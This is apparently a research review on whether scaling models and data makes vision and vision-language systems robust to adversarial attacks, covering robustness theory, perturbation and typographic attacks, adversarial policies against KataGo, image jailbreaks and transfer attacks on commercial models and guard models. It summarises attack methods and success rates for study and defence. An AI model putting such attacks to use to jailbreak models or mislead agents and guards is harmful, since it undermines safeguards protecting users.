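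In the Gaussian task, the learner never trains against attacks. It only averages examples, and enough data make the average robust. Ordinary scaling of data would eventually work if real networks behaved the same way, but Carmon and colleagues' own experiment suggests that they do not. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and trained one network with adversarial training and another without. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network got 62.5% of attacked test images right, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method they list that used no extra images. The network trained without attacks got 96.4% of normal images right and 0% of attacked ones.

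Robust learning does not always take more data than ordinary learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) show that, when a family of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one, the number of examples needed on the hardest possible data is the same for ordinary and robust learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the earlier gap because ordinary learning is unusually easy on the Gaussian task.

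Their methods still depend on training against attacks. They train many models to resist the perturbations, each on a random part of the data, and take a majority vote. A single model trained this way can fail even in very simple families. Montasser also proved that the number of models needed for the vote can grow exponentially with the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. At a VC dimension of 10, the worst case is 2,047 models, although many natural families need far fewer.

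### More parameters

More data can also make a larger model necessary. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs, where $\|x - x'\|$ is the Euclidean distance between them. If a model's output is 1 for an image and its answer changes when the output falls below 0, a perturbation must have a length of at least $1/L$ to succeed. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness.

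Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ values each. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the noise in the labels, and let the model's average squared error on the training data be below $s^2$ by a margin $\gamma$. Then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are typically enough to fit $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, but the fit then has a Lipschitz constant of at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Reducing the constant to around 1 requires about $nd$ parameters.

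The main idea of the proof is short:

1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. This property is called isoperimetry.
2. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is therefore very unlikely to match $n$ random labels of +1 and −1. The probability is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them matches is at most about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$.
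4. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

To apply the law to real images, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixel values with a smaller "effective dimension", because natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. They called the exercise highly speculative. The last row below shows the same calculation with a published estimate of ImageNet's effective dimension, which they cite.

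| Dataset | Images | Effective dimension | Parameters needed | Robustly trained networks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15–150 | 10⁶–10⁷ | Robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at about 3 × 10⁶ |
| ImageNet | 14 million | About 700–7,000 | 10¹⁰–10¹¹ | 10⁸–10⁹ parameters |
| ImageNet, lower estimate | 14 million | 40 | About 6 × 10⁸ | 10⁸–10⁹ parameters |

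Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were 10 to 1,000 times too small. But if the effective dimension is 40, some networks of that time were already large enough. They preferred the higher range because images that lie close together can behave as if they had more dimensions, but the uncertainty covers more than a factor of 100.

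Some current models are large enough by either estimate. The largest Qwen3-VL model has 2.35 × 10¹¹ parameters, and the vision transformer that Dehghani and colleagues trained in 2023 has 2.2 × 10¹⁰. But the requirement grows with the number of training images. For a billion images, the higher estimate is roughly 7 × 10¹¹ to 7 × 10¹² parameters. The encoder in most Qwen3-VL models has about 4 × 10⁸. It isn't clear whether to also count the parameters of the language model, which never receives the pixels.

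If developers increase parameters ($p$) and training images ($n$) by the same factor, $nd/p$ and the bound stay the same. The bound relaxes only if parameters grow faster than data. Copying a large model's behaviour into a small one can improve on the bound by at most a logarithmic factor, unless the large model is exponentially large.

### Whether enough parameters would be sufficient

The law gives a minimum number of parameters for robustness, but a model that meets the minimum can still be as fragile as a smaller one. Some people have taken the law to mean that scaling far beyond today's models will be sufficient, which does not follow. Part of their reading is reasonable, because if small networks cannot fit their data smoothly, their long record of failed defences is weak evidence about much larger ones.

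Bubeck and Sellke showed that about $nd$ parameters can be enough for a smooth fit. Their construction stores every training image and places a smooth bump around it, with the height set by the label. Randomly drawn points in high dimensions are so far apart that the bumps don't overlap. However, a new image is usually also far from every stored one, so the function returns zero whatever the image shows. The construction proves that a smooth fit to the training data exists, but not that it would be robustly accurate on new images. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relationship between smooth fitting and robust accuracy on new images as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) tries to connect them.

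Ordinary training also has to find a robust solution among the many that fit the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in certain two-layer networks, gradient training favours fragile solutions even when robust ones exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to clustered data, where networks with more parameters than they need generalise well to normal inputs but end up fragile. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes one way this happens, in which the network averages the distinct features of a class instead of detecting each separately. More detailed labels can lead training to separate the features, which gives some hope that captions help, although the proofs cover simple artificial data.

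Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that training can move a network away from a robust solution. They trained a simple network, whose errors they could calculate exactly, to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. When they started it from a perfect solution, further training reduced the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. From an ordinary start, the same network learned a perfect solution with 50 million fresh examples but not with one million. A more standard network trained on 50 million examples remained vulnerable.

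### What the law assumes

The law applies only to models whose training error falls below the level set by noise in the labels, which means they have memorised some of that noise. Without noise, a small smooth model might fit everything perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a real task as noise, but this is an interpretation. They expect that a version of the law without noise would have to consider how models learn. They also point out that the law does not apply if training stops at the noise level. A large encoder that sees each web image only a few times may never memorise enough for the law to apply.

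The assumption of isoperimetry matters just as much. Bubeck and Sellke allow mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each kind of object, but nobody has shown that natural images fit this description. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption but gets a much weaker bound. For general data, the bound is on the order of $n^{1/d}$, according to the summary in *Does Order Matter*. With 14 million images and an effective dimension of 40, that is about 1.5, which rules out almost nothing.

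Other assumptions seem less important. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that classifiers need a similar number of parameters, about $nd$, using a different measure of stability. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, as well as examples that are not independent. The original theorem also assumes that weights are limited in size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes that assumption for two-layer networks, but Bubeck and Sellke had shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law.

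A more serious problem for practical use is that the Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function is at its steepest point. A function that is almost flat on average can still have a very large constant because it is steep in a few places, perhaps where no real image lies. A model with too few parameters must be very steep somewhere, but most images could still be safe from attack. The law therefore gives the minimum number of parameters needed for smoothness everywhere, and high robust accuracy might need fewer. The MNIST networks, which became fairly robust at about a fifth of the lowest estimate, are consistent with this.

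### Whether high dimensions make attacks inevitable

Other theorems suggest that no amount of scale would be enough. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they tested their standard network on 20 million random points from the two spheres, but an attacker starting from a point on the inner sphere could find an error an average of 0.18 away. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

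They proved that this happens with any model that makes even rare errors. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $d$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance. If natural images behaved like this, the steady gains in accuracy that come with scale would improve robustness extremely slowly.

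Natural images probably allow much more robustness. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the nearest errors were only 1.3 away. In theory, the network could have been much more robust without being more accurate.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allowed for a much wider range of data. They considered images with values between 0 and 1 and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of an error, with probability at least

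$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

$U_c$ measures how concentrated a class is. It equals 1 if images of the class are spread evenly over all possible images and grows as they are concentrated in a smaller region. For a distance of 10, attacks are nearly certain to exist unless $U_c$ approaches about 10²⁷⁵. It could be that large for real images, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and if the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, $U_c$ is infinite. Nobody knows the true value. The formula is also weak when the limit applies to the change in each pixel value. At a limit of 8/255, it does not guarantee that attacks exist, even for evenly spread images.

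Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone doesn't cause this vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. The fundamental limit on robustness stayed the same relative to the size of the image, but ordinarily trained classifiers became easier to attack, so the added vulnerability came from training. More complex images seemed to lower the limit. CIFAR-10 images have about as many values as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56, yet classifiers were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats such results as a warning about geometry, and suggests they probably don't explain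 practical attacks by themselves.

Human vision is the best reason to doubt that the limits are severe. A theorem that applies to every classifier also applies to people, who easily recognise most of the perturbed images that mislead models. Schmidt and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier result of the same kind. An attack computed for a particular person's visual system might still succeed, but it is hard to argue that geometry forces models to fail on images that people find easy.

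In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest how people might classify images differently from networks. They estimated that natural photographs of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions. They then sampled the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, and these varied in about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. A region that extends in nearly every dimension is close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the most robust networks' regions had far more than 20.

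The measurement may partly reflect the weakness it is meant to explain. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident, so if small adjustments are enough, the samples will be almost as varied as the noise. The measurement is still useful for comparing kinds of training. An ImageNet classifier's regions filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP's regions filled over 135,000, whether the caption described a bedroom or was a string of random letters.

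## What ordinary growth in size and data has done for robustness

Researchers cannot work out from theory how robust a real model of a given size will be, so they have measured it, mostly on published models that were not trained to resist attacks. Larger models usually do better on images that are hard for every model. But when an attacker computes a perturbation for one particular model, size has helped little or not at all.

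### Distorted photographs

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tested them on six kinds of distortion: random shifts in colour and brightness; two types of semi-transparent geometric pattern laid over the picture; the main object pasted onto a new background; noise, blur and similar corruptions; and paintings, sketches and other artistic versions in place of photographs. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after distortion, averaged over the six kinds.

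They fitted one line for the number of training images $D$ and another for the number of parameters $P$, with the success rate $S$ in per cent:

$$S = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D \qquad\qquad S = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} P$$

Attack success rates are about 3.2 points lower with ten times as much data and about 13.4 points lower with a model ten times as large. The fitted lines reach zero at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ images, 18 million times the largest training set in the study, and at 3.5 × 10¹⁰ parameters, only 12 times the largest model. Some current models are larger than that, but for one of them, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the line gives an impossible success rate of −11%. The true curve has to flatten before it reaches zero, and the study can't establish where because its largest model has 2.9 billion parameters.

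The two lines also partly measure the same thing, because developers tend to train larger models on more data. The correlation between the two in this sample is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

$$S = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} P$$

The effect of data shrinks to about a seventh of its earlier size. For a model with a billion parameters, this formula reaches zero only at about 10⁵⁴ images. The researchers also fitted separate lines by data source. These reach zero at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ images for data not crawled from the web, such as curated collections, and at 7.7 × 10¹⁵ for web-crawled data. All these estimates come from the same 36 models, and they differ too much to support a forecast.

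The source of the images mattered as well as their number. The lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, was against the largest DINOv2 model, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images. Rates were slightly higher against two SigLIP models, which learned to match images with captions using about 155 times as many images. Among CLIP models of one size, increasing the training data from 400 million to 2.5 billion images from the same source lowered the rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. The rate was 18.5% against a model of that size trained on 2 billion images from other sources.

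These averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. For the model that averaged 18.5%, the most opaque circle pattern succeeded on 69.8% of images, so an attacker could do much better than average just by choosing among the existing distortions. None of these distortions was tailored to a particular model, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

People still did better than the models. Six volunteers got over 93% of images right at every strength of one geometric pattern, while at full strength the best models missed about 13% of the images that people recognised. One of the two models that came closest to people was a ResNet50 with only 26 million parameters, which the researchers had trained on a similar pattern.

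### Perturbations computed for the model

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of test that Zimmerli and colleagues left out. They compared two LLaVA models that had the same CLIP encoder but language models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They attacked both with white-box access at 8/255, using a one-step attack and a much stronger one that adjusts the image over 100 steps. Each cell below gives the 7-billion model's score, then the 13-billion model's. Higher is better, and caption scores can exceed 100 because they measure similarity to captions written by people.

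| Task | Normal images | One-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 119.0 → 123.7 | 95.6 → 106.4 | 12.5 → 7.0 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | 77.2 → 77.6 | 63.1 → 64.9 | 7.2 → 4.4 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 59.2 → 62.9 | 48.2 → 50.9 | 15.7 → 23.1 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 36.7 → 40.0 | 24.0 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 10.5 |
| Questions from blind users (VizWiz) | 39.9 → 41.2 | 35.2 → 36.5 | 9.3 → 7.5 |
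| General questions (VQAv2) | 70.0 → 75.4 | 57.2 → 62.5 | 26.7 → 33.6 |

With normal images and under the weak attack, the larger model did better on every task. Under the strong attack, it did better on three tasks and worse on three. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the encoder's vectors and that a larger language model cannot recover the lost information.

Another of their experiments shows how a larger model can look robust when it isn't. They took COCO images that they had already attacked and put a string of random characters before the request for a caption. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose to 94.6 and the 13-billion-parameter model's to 111.7, not far below its normal score. When they computed new perturbations with the random string in place, the scores fell to 28.2 and 30.3, and the larger model's lead shrank from 17 points to 2.

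A larger language model also gave no protection in more recent tests. In *Mind the Spike* (2026), white-box perturbations of 1/255 switched certain unusually large internal values on or off in 95–100% of attempts on Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The attack targeted those values rather than the answers, and accuracy on general questions changed by at most three points. The result shows that the values were no harder to control in larger models, but not that the models' answers were equally easy to corrupt at every size.

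Two black-box studies of Qwen2.5-VL found no clear gain in robustness from size. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tried four transfer attacks on the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded on 50–71% of image–text pairs, and success rates for the two sizes never differed by more than two percentage points. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), an attack that learns from the target's replies succeeded 47.4% of the time against the 72-billion-parameter model and 21.0% against the 7-billion-parameter one. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the larger model's vision is more fragile, since a more capable model may also give the attacker more informative replies.

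All these comparisons mainly enlarge the language model, so they leave open whether a much larger encoder would be harder to attack.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues paired one language model with each of four encoders that had been trained differently. CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on varied web images, did clearly better under the one-step attack than DINOv2 and an encoder trained on ImageNet. Under the strongest attack, all four failed almost completely, with COCO caption scores of 6.3 and 7.3 for CLIP and SigLIP and 2.1 and 2.7 for the other two. DINOv2 was among the weakest here, although the same family did best on Zimmerli and colleagues' distortions, so resistance to ordinary distortions is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to optimised attacks.

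Larger input images did not clearly help or hurt, although the linearity explanation predicts that they would hurt. Raising CLIP's resolution from 224 to 336 pixels improved its scores on five of six tasks under the strongest attack, while a similar change to SigLIP gave mixed results. Adding a second encoder gave limited protection. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues computed perturbations on DINOv2 alone and then passed the images through both DINOv2 and SigLIP, the caption score still fell from 125.9 to 24.2.

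### Misleading written labels

A misleading label leaves the real object in plain view, so a capable model could still identify it. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 660 kinds of object beside sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". They had models choose between the object and the word. With the notes blanked out, most models chose correctly almost every time.

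The notes cut the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type encoders by an average of 26 points. An encoder's size made no noticeable difference, but its training data did. One design, ViT-B/16, scored from 68% to 92% depending on the dataset it was trained on. More data could even lower the score. The same design scored 80.1% after training on the "large" version of the DataComp dataset and 68.4% after training on the "extra large" one.

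Full vision-language models gave a different result:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 58.4% (7 billion) | 58.0% (13 billion) | 84.9% (34 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 58.1% (4 billion) | 52.0% (12 billion) | 81.7% (27 billion) |

All the LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, which scored only 33.9% on its own. The largest model reached 84.9%, so the encoder's output must still have contained information about the object. This is probably why a larger language model can help against labels but not against strong perturbations, which change the encoder's output itself.

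Larger models were not always more robust, though. In both families the medium model did no better than the small one, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 96.8% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 84.7%, but the two may differ in more than size. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that size helps but does not alone determine robustness.

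Size may help only when the image clearly contradicts the text. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) added misleading text to images and had Qwen3.5 models judge whether each image was real or AI-generated. The larger models were more accurate on normal images, but either the 9-billion or the 27-billion model was the most easily misled in seven of ten settings, and the 4-billion model was in the other three. If size made no difference, we would still expect one of the two larger models to be the worst in about seven of ten settings, so this is weak evidence that size does harm, and it gives no sign that size protects. An image of a clock clearly contradicts the word "taxi", but few images show clearly whether a machine made them, so a model has more reason to rely on the text.

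### Misleading surroundings

Objects and backgrounds can mislead a model even when an image contains no text. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested this on 194 published CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to tell blonde hair from other hair, and the person's gender was the misleading cue. In a harder test, UrbanCars, they had to tell city cars from country cars in composite images where both the background and a nearby object could mislead. For example, an image might show a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light.

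The researchers scored each model by its worst-group accuracy. If $g$ is a combination of the correct answer and the cues, such as a country car with a city background and a city object, this is

$$\min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

This measure is stricter than average accuracy, but it is still an average within each group, and nobody optimised the images to fool a model. The table gives rank correlations. A value of 1 would mean that models with more parameters or data always scored higher, and 0 would mean that there was no tendency either way.

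| | Ordinary accuracy (ImageNet) | One misleading cue | Two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image encoder changed. The larger encoder had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them, with an average gain of 2.6 points. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by an average of 4.2 points, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, which looks more like instability than steady harm. In one SigLIP 2 series, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the model grew.

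On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for images where the background and the object both matched the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Larger models seem to have become better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. This fits the argument that training rewards any pattern that predicts well on average, even if it is unreliable.

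For data, the correlation was about the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Curation seemed to matter too. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, but DFNDR-2B was released with a particular family of models, so their design may explain some of it.

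Sarridis and colleagues seem to contradict Zimmerli and colleagues, who found that size mattered far more than data, but differences between their tests could explain this. Noise and overlaid patterns remove information from an image, and a larger model may get more out of what is left. In UrbanCars the car is easy to see, but the model must have learned which cues to ignore, and that depends on the examples it has seen. More examples do not correct every learned association, however. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that increasing a SigLIP model's training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples did not reduce its associations between gender and occupation.

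### Superhuman Go programs

One reason to expect robustness from scale is the general premise that a sufficiently capable system will stop making mistakes that people easily avoid. The board game Go is a good test of this premise because programs play far better than any person, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the programs train by trying to beat an opponent.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. The researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's weights.

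The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early by passing. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the protected version, they got an attacker that leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

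This cyclic attack needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. The attacking program itself loses to amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from the program's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

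KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered with further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. The table shows selected win rates against different versions.

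| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
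| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that extra training weakened KataGo. Most of these wins used variants of the ring, which people find no harder to handle than the original. One attacker used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

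The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version when it searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096. More search also helped, but KataGo still lost most games even when searching 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical to find.

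The results show that superhuman ability is not enough for robustness, but they are a less direct guide to vision-language models. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. Models trained on images from the whole web do not have that particular limitation. The researchers also compared different defences and amounts of search rather than networks of steadily increasing size, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would fix the cyclic weakness.

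## Do perturbed images still mislead the largest models?

Most of the evidence so far on size and perturbations comes from open models. Companies keep the weights of their most capable models secret, so researchers test those with transfer attacks, which use other models to craft the perturbed images. This test is fair, because real attackers don't have the weights either, and it is also demanding. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an attack that refined each image with about 800 queries to the target succeeded on at most 3% of images. The best attacks that sent no queries succeeded on 96%, 84% and 64%, respectively.

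A successful transfer also reveals something about the target, because the image can only work if that model responds to the same patterns as the open encoders used to compute it. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for this overlap directly in two open vision-language models, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5. They compared the models' vectors for 1,000 captioned images with those of CLIP encoders, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

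$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one model's vector for the same image, minus that model's average vector, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if two models arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and rescaling, and 0 if their arrangements have nothing in common. CLIP's arrangement overlapped with those of both models. A high score doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer. Nobody outside the companies can compute the score for closed models, so the transfer results are the main evidence that those models overlap with CLIP. They don't show that closed models contain CLIP, because training on similar captioned images could produce the same fragile patterns.

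### Jailbreaks that did not transfer

An early large study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025), gave grounds for hope. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues computed images meant to draw useful answers to a wide range of harmful requests, and tried them on more than 40 open models.

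With white-box access, the attack succeeded within 500 search steps on all 30 models targeted individually, whether or not their language models had gone through safety training. But an image that worked on one model had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once produced images that worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

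The researchers then made near-copies of one model to find out how similar two models must be for a jailbreak to transfer. All the copies started from the same weights, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful their answers were. The attacked model scored about 87.5%. The jailbreak raised the scores of copies trained on additional data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. A copy trained for three passes through the data instead of one scored about 40% with the jailbreak and roughly 30% without it. The jailbreak had no effect on a copy that differed only in that the connection between encoder and language model was trained alone first. Images computed on eight of these models transferred strongly to the ninth, except when the ninth was that last copy. A company that builds a product by lightly retraining a public model may therefore have less protection than these results suggest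 at first.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the connection between encoder and language model determines whether an attack transfers. They also point out that an image of 512 × 512 pixels has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, while a text attack of 20 word fragments has only about $10^{100}$ possible strings. With so many possible images, a search can find one that fools eight models at once without exploiting a weakness they share with a ninth. They do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they say that a different search might have changed their findings.

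### Forcing an answer and changing what a model sees

In these jailbreaks, the attacker chose the words, and the search adjusted the pixels until the language model produced them. An attacker can instead make the model misidentify an image, so that it describes a photograph of a motorboat as one of sheep. Forcing particular words depends on the whole path from pixels to text, including a connection that each developer trains separately. To cause a misidentification, it is enough for the encoder's vectors to resemble those for another picture. If encoders represent pictures in similar ways, misidentifications should transfer between models much better than forced outputs.

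False perceptions also carry over to tasks the attacker did not prepare for. Nie and colleagues computed perturbations to make one picture resemble another, then asked six commercial models ordinary questions about the originals. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on normal images to 16.1% on altered ones.

Guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model, show the same difference. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to make harmless pictures that a guard would reject as unsafe whatever text a user sent with them. Pictures optimised to make the guard output "unsafe" for a fixed list of requests work poorly with other requests, so they mainly optimised the pictures to change how the guard represented them. Success rates on four guard models were 78–84% with requests the attacker had not seen. The attacks relied on white-box access, so these rates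 don't show whether the pictures would also work on unfamiliar models.

Making a model misperceive an image is usually not enough to hijack an agent. A model that reports sheep instead of a motorboat is wrong, but it is still carrying out its user's request. To make an agent take a particular action, an attacker needs something closer to the forced outputs that failed to transfer, unless the action follows directly from what the agent sees, such as buying the product in a photograph.

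### Results on commercial models in 2026

Nie and colleagues tested their attack, O-Attack, on 24 models, ten of which they class as frontier commercial models. They computed every perturbation on the same three CLIP encoders, without querying the tested models. They designed each perturbation to make a model mistake a photograph for a different picture, the target. The model described both the altered photograph and the target, and a judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success.

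At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across the ten models. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the lowest was 62.3%, for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. The researchers also tried smaller budgets on six of the ten models, and the average for those six rose from 47.7% at 8/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. Some models were much more sensitive to the budget than others. For Kimi K2.5, the rate rose from 25% at 8/255 to 79.7% at 16/255.

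The same models looked far safer against older attacks. M-Attack had a reported success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but only 29.1% against GPT-5.4. O-Attack, using the same three encoders, budget and judge, reached 77.2% against GPT-5.4. Most of the model's resistance to the known attack therefore disappeared when the attack improved, so M-Attack's lower success rate was weak evidence that newer models were becoming robust.

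The study's other 14 models, many of them small and open, help distinguish real robustness from resistance to older attacks. If frontier models were truly more robust, they should keep their advantage as attacks improve.

| Attack, all at 16/255 | Ten frontier models | Fourteen other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36.2% | 49.1% | 12.9 points |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0% | 54.0% | 10.0 points |
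| MPCAttack | 64.6% | 71.5% | 6.9 points |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5% | 69.6% | 4.1 points |
| O-Attack | 77.1% | 81.7% | 4.6 points |

Most of the advantage disappeared. The remaining four or five points may be a small gain in robustness or may reflect which models are in each group. The most resistant of all 24 models, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, was not in the frontier group. O-Attack succeeded against it on 49.2% of images, while no earlier attack had exceeded 23.4%. It is too early to tell whether the model is more robust or just less like CLIP.

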